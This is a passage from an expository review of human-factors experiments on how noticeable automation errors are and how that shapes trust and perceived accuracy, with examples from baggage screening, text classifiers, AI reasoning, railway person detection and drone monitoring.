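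Trust ratings are not always higher for aids prone to false alarms than for aids prone to misses. Sanchez cites a driving experiment by Gupta, Bisantz and Singh in which drivers reported less trust in a skid warning prone to false alarms. But the "false alarms" in that study were warnings that came too early and the "misses" were warnings that came too late, so the study did not compare unnecessary warnings with failures to warn.

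A single trust rating can be a poor guide to behaviour. In Sanchez's study, drivers who experienced false alarms trusted the system more overall than those who experienced misses, yet they checked its alarms more often and checked less often when it was silent. Among younger adults who experienced errors throughout the hour, the difference during silence emerged in the first 30 minutes. Those in the miss group took longer to stop checking alarms, even though all their alarms had been correct.

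Researchers also disagree about whether trust causes the change in response. Chancey and colleagues found that trust partly explained the effect of false alarms on compliance. Wiczorek and Manzey varied how often alarms were right and found that people's estimates of that rate predicted how often they responded, but could not establish that trust played a part. A screener who knows that most of the software's boxes are wrong may check each one because checking is sensible, even if she values the software for rarely missing a knife.

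## Whether people notice the error

Large errors and errors on easy tasks may reduce trust more than other errors only because more people notice them. A baggage screener who never learns that her software missed a knife has no reason to trust it less, and she is far more likely to spot a missed knife on top of the clothes than one behind a laptop.

Suppose two aids each check 100 bags and make ten errors. One makes all its errors on easy bags, and the other makes them all on hard bags. Each error the screener notices lowers her trust by one point.

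| | Errors on easy bags | Errors on hard bags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 10 | 10 |
| Errors noticed | 9 | 4 |
| Accuracy she would infer | 91% | 96% |
| Trust lost | 9 points | 4 points |
| Trust lost per error made | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Trust lost per error noticed | 1 | 1 |

This screener loses the same amount of trust after each error she notices, whether the bag was easy or hard. An experimenter who knew only how many errors each aid had made would still conclude that easy errors reduce trust more than twice as much as hard ones, because she notices more of them. But under Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, an error she notices on an easy bag should reduce her trust more than one she notices on a hard bag. Researchers need to know which errors people noticed to tell the two explanations apart.

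The same problem arises with error size. Someone without a thermometer will probably not realise that a forecast was one degree out but will notice an error of ten degrees. If trust depended only on the errors people notice, errors too small to detect would not reduce it. Diminishing sensitivity instead implies that the first unit of error reduces trust the most. Participants in Dietvorst's number-machine study saw the right answer after every attempt, so differences in noticing can hardly explain why they preferred the model that was sometimes perfect.

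### Sentences about jackets and laptops

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, 225 participants each read 30 sentences from descriptions of products that people wanted to buy. Each sentence came with a label, "jacket" or "laptop", and participants had to say whether it was correct, which makes it possible to estimate how many errors they noticed. Nobody told them the right answers. At the end, they estimated how many of the 30 labels had been right.

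The researchers had chosen sentences of different difficulty by asking 54 other people to label a larger set. Everyone correctly labelled the easy sentences, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". About 70 to 80 per cent got the difficult ones right. On the "impossible" ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", people's accuracy was close to chance.

Four groups of 45 participants saw the same mixture of ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. For three of the groups, eight of the 30 labels were wrong, so the classifier was 73 per cent accurate. The table shows the average number of labels participants rejected, calculated from how often they agreed with the classifier.

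| Wrong labels | Labels rejected | Perceived accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on easy sentences | 10.8 | 66% | 73% |
| 8 on difficult sentences | 6.3 | 73% | 73% |
| 8 on impossible sentences | 4.2 | 78% | 73% |
| None | 3.3 | 82% | 100% |

The aid was actually 73 per cent accurate. The three groups that saw errors all differed significantly from each other in how accurate they thought it was. People significantly underestimated its accuracy after easy errors and overestimated it after impossible ones. After difficult errors, their estimates did not differ significantly from the actual figure.

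Participants noticed errors on easy sentences more often than errors on difficult or impossible ones. Assuming they accepted correct labels about as often as the other groups did, they rejected nearly all eight wrong labels on easy sentences, about four on difficult sentences and about three on impossible ones.

Differences in how many errors people noticed are enough to explain the differences in perceived accuracy. People who saw easy errors rejected 7.5 more labels than the group that saw no errors and rated the classifier's accuracy 16 percentage points lower, or about 2 points per extra rejection. People who saw difficult errors rejected 3 more labels than the no-error group and rated accuracy 9 points lower, or 3 points per extra rejection. One wrong label in 30 lowers actual accuracy by 3.3 points, so each easy error people noticed does not seem to have lowered perceived accuracy by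 more than that.

This may not be true of trust. Participants could estimate the number they were asked for without judging anyone's competence, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them who or what had labelled the sentences. When participants rated the classifier's performance from 1 to 7, the average was 5.29 after easy errors and 5.49 after difficult ones, which was not a significant difference. The average was significantly higher after impossible errors, at 5.87.

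The impossible sentences also differ from most hard cases because their correct labels depended on what the writer had in mind. "Jacket" was the wrong label for "a new cheap one" only because the writer meant a laptop, and some participants thought that either label would be correct for such sentences. If screening software misses a knife behind a laptop computer in a bag, a screener who later finds the knife will know that the software was wrong.

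### Why a perfect classifier seemed to make mistakes

A fifth group saw 30 easy sentences, all with correct labels, and estimated the classifier's accuracy at 95 per cent. The group that saw a perfect classifier label the mixed sentences estimated its accuracy at only 82 per cent. Ambiguous cases can therefore make an aid seem less accurate even when it makes no errors.

This is partly because people sometimes think a correct answer is wrong. Participants rejected about three correct labels in the mixed set and almost none in the easy set. They would have rejected more, but they tended to accept a label when in doubt, as several of them explained.

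People who saw the perfect classifier on mixed sentences estimated that 5.4 of its labels were wrong, about two more than they had rejected. The paper suggests that they accepted some labels but remembered being unsure about them. However, the task also included two attention checks, which looked like ordinary sentences but told participants to answer "no". If participants counted those answers as mistakes by the classifier, that could explain most of the difference.

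The researchers explain the effect of easy errors with the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Obvious mistakes may be easier to recall than doubtful ones and so have too much influence on the final estimate. Recalling errors differs from noticing them, since a person can notice ten errors and later remember only the three most glaring. This explanation also doesn't require people to judge the aid's ability.

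The data give little support to the idea that obvious mistakes dominated people's memories. If they had, people who saw easy errors should have estimated more mistakes than the number of labels they rejected, but they rejected 10.8 labels and estimated 10.2 mistakes. They underestimated the classifier's accuracy mainly because they had also rejected about three correct labels on the difficult and impossible sentences.

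### Flaws in an AI's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants an image and a short text about a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the situation was morally acceptable. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or altered it by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

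| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell almost in proportion to the share of participants who reported an error. For all three kinds of flaw, it was 0.15 to 0.20 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of participants who reported one. One would expect this if errors that people overlook don't reduce trust and the three kinds of flaw reduce it by about the same amount when people notice them.

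Distrust may also lead people to report errors. Nearly one in six participants reported an error in reasoning that had none, and some of them may have done so because they disliked the AI's verdict. Trust correlated much more strongly with agreement with the verdict (.82) than with reporting an error (−.45).

Park and colleagues also varied the AI's tone, which could affect whether people noticed an error without changing the error itself. People were less likely to report an error when the AI used confident wording, such as "without doubt". The estimated effect implies that if half of people reported an error after neutral wording, about 38 per cent would do so after confident wording. The study found no change in average trust. If trust depended only on noticing the error, it should have risen by about 0.2 points, by the ratio above, but a study with about 270 people for each tone could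 easily have missed a rise that small.

### Missed people beside a railway

A researcher can also try to make every error easy to notice. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) did this by showing each original image beside a copy in which a transparent red ellipse covered each person that a simulated AI had supposedly detected.

In each of three experiments, 33 people saw 48 sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. A video had told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. They rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 ("very poorly") to 100 ("very well"), first for each image and then for the whole sequence. The table shows the average ratings of whole sequences.

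| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Missed someone who was easy to see | 53.9 | – | – |
| False alarm | – | 78.8 | – |
| Missed someone hard to see and gave a false alarm | – | – | 65.1 |

Missing someone who was easy to see lowered the rating by 12 points more than missing someone who was hard to see. But the second kind of miss still lowered it by 29 points, so participants did not excuse the AI just because its task was difficult.

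A missed person's position had the strongest effect on the ratings. The next table shows this effect in the first experiment. "In the path" means that a passing train would hit the person. Müller combined the two longer distances for people who were easy to see, because few of these people were far away.

| Position of the missed person | Hard to see | Easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| In the path, under 40 metres away | 36.3 | 44.9 |
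| In the path, 40 to 80 metres away | 56.9 | 45.7 (over 40 metres) |
| In the path, over 80 metres away | 62.3 | |
| Outside the path, under 40 metres away | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Outside the path, 40 to 80 metres away | 76.5 | 66.9 (over 40 metres) |
| Outside the path, over 80 metres away | 81.9 | |

Distance may affect ratings partly because a nearby person looks larger, which makes the error easier to notice. Noticing does not explain the effect of being in the train's path well. People at similar distances should look about the same size, yet among nearby people who were hard to see, ratings were 32 points lower for those in the path. Among people who were easy to see, the gap was still about 20 points.

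Danger explains this better, because participants seem to have rated the AI partly on whether it would prevent a collision, even though they knew it could not judge danger. This fits the finding by Freel and colleagues that severe misclassifications reduce trust more than minor ones. Müller suggests that participants judged the AI on the larger task of driving a train safely instead of the task it was assigned.

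The effect of visibility on ratings also depended on where the missed person was. Missing a person who was hard to see got lower ratings than missing one who was easy to see when the person was in the path and close to the train, but higher ratings in the other positions. Misses of hard-to-see people may therefore have got higher ratings overall partly because people who are hard to see are often far away, which gives the train time to brake.

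Timing may have contributed too. People tended to look small at the start of a sequence and larger later, so in a typical hard miss the AI was slow to detect someone, while in a typical easy miss it lost someone it had already found. Participants may have thought it odd for an AI to lose a person, however visible that person was.

### How far the display equalised noticing

Some of the missed people were barely visible, although Müller describes all the errors as easy to detect. The side-by-side display let participants compare the two versions, but it did not mark the people the AI had missed. In a false alarm, however, a red ellipse marked an object such as a safety vest.

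Participants also explained each rating in writing, which gives a rough idea of what they noticed. In the second experiment, a third of the sequences contained a miss and another third a false alarm. Participants mentioned a miss in 30.4 per cent of all sequences and a false alarm in 28.3 per cent. If these mentions all referred to real errors, participants mentioned about 91 per cent of the misses and 85 per cent of the false alarms. They may have noticed other errors without writing about them.

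The misses in that experiment were all of people who were hard to see, so participants failed to notice perhaps a tenth of such misses. If participants rated the sequences with unnoticed misses at 95, as if those sequences had no errors, and rated the rest at 54, the average for easy misses, the overall average would be 58. That is 4 points higher than for easy misses, so unequal noticing could explain about a third of the 12-point gap.

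Ratings also did not keep rising as the missed people became harder to see. Among the hard misses in the first experiment, the average rating was 56 for the least difficult, 73 for the intermediate and 70 for the most difficult. If participants had overlooked many of the most difficult misses, the average for those should have been closer to 95.

People who noticed the misses also seem to have done so quickly. Misses that lasted for two images got an average rating of 69, compared with 56 for three images and 58 for all ten. Some people may have overlooked the briefest misses, but showing the error for more than three images made no further difference to the ratings.

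How easily people noticed the errors also can't explain why false alarms got better ratings than misses in the second experiment, because the red ellipse should have made false alarms at least as noticeable. Danger again seems more important. Outside the train's path, misses got lower ratings than false alarms only when the person or object was close (69 compared with 78). Further away, the ratings were nearly the same, but participants may have overlooked some distant misses, which would have hidden a difference.

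Comparing the two kinds of rating gives some support to the availability explanation. People rated whole sequences lower than the average of their own ratings for the ten images. The gap was 15 points when the AI missed someone easy to see, 8 points when it missed someone hard to see, and almost nothing when it made no errors. Both ratings came from the same people looking at the same errors, so noticing probably doesn't explain much of the gap. A few bad images seem to carry extra weight in an overall judgement, particularly when the mistake is obvious. But participants could also have reasonably decided that briefly losing sight of someone near a railway spoils the whole sequence.

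### Equally noticeable errors and longer use

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones in a simulation, using a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount after both kinds of error, but people complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. Differences in how noticeable the errors are therefore cannot be the only reason they affect behaviour differently.

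People may notice each error and still not realise how often errors occur. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. The aid was initially right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had fallen.

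For the aid that was initially 75 per cent reliable, Tan and colleagues estimate that reliability had to fall by about 18 points for participants to have an even chance of reporting a decline within 20 trials. After 100 trials, a fall of 2.5 points was enough. The 18-point figure is an extrapolation, since no aid declined by more than 10 points. Short exposure makes detection difficult because even an 18-point fall adds only three or four errors over 20 trials.

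The second figure overstates how perceptive people were, because the same model implies that after 100 trials a typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline even when there was none. For the aid that started at 90 per cent, the chance of such a false alarm was 9 per cent, and reliability had to fall by 4.6 points before a participant had an even chance of reporting a decline. People used to a very reliable aid seem slower to conclude that it has got slightly worse, but they also raise fewer false alarms.

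However, using an aid for longer does not correct for noticing some errors more often than others. A screener who notices nine in ten easy errors and four in ten hard ones may still do so after thousands of bags, and so become more certain of a wrong estimate. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study in the journal *Human Factors*, varies both how much experience people have with an aid and how noticeable its errors are. It examines whether people's estimates change when the aid's reliability changes (sensitivity) and whether they match its true reliability (calibration). Estimates can be sensitive but poorly calibrated. For example, the screener might correctly see that one program is better than another but overestimate both, because she overlooks the same share of each program's errors.

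### Separating noticing from judgements of competence

To test whether errors on easy cases reduce trust because they suggest incompetence, an experimenter has to ensure that people notice errors on easy and hard cases equally often. The simplest way is to reveal the right answer after every case. But a knife behind a laptop may look obvious once people know it is there, so the experimenter should measure difficulty with a separate group who do not know the answers.

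A researcher could instead change the number of errors so that people notice as many hard ones as easy ones. If people notice 90 per cent of easy errors and 40 per cent of hard ones, then four easy errors and nine hard ones will each produce 3.6 noticed errors on average. Giving everyone ten errors and comparing those who noticed the same number would be less reliable. People who spot most of the hard errors are probably better at the task, and they may trust the aid less because they need it less.

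It is not enough for both groups to notice the errors equally often. They should also see the same mixture of cases, since ambiguous cases lower perceived accuracy even without errors. The errors should come at the same points in the sequence and carry the same danger, which was not true of the people Müller's AI missed. Participants could watch the aid work without making decisions themselves, so that hard errors don't do more damage because fewer people catch them.

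Asking people to rate their trust after each case, as well as at the end, would help show why obvious errors affect trust more than other errors. If the main reason is that obvious errors are easier to remember, their extra effect should be small at first and grow as people forget the other errors. If people instead treat obvious errors as evidence of the aid's ability, the effect should appear at once, including in their expectations for hard cases they have not yet seen.

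Existing experiments meet some of these conditions. In the school mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, every participant knew whether ChatGPT had failed and immediately made a new prediction, so differences in what people noticed or remembered are unlikely to explain why easy failures lowered expectations more than hard ones. In their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in bids between easy and hard errors, which they consider about equally noticeable.

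Researchers could easily extend the experiment with jackets and laptops in the same way, by showing half of the participants the correct label after each sentence and asking everyone to rate their trust as well as the classifier's accuracy. If an error's effect on trust depends only on whether people notice it, easy and difficult errors should reduce trust equally among the participants who see the correct labels.
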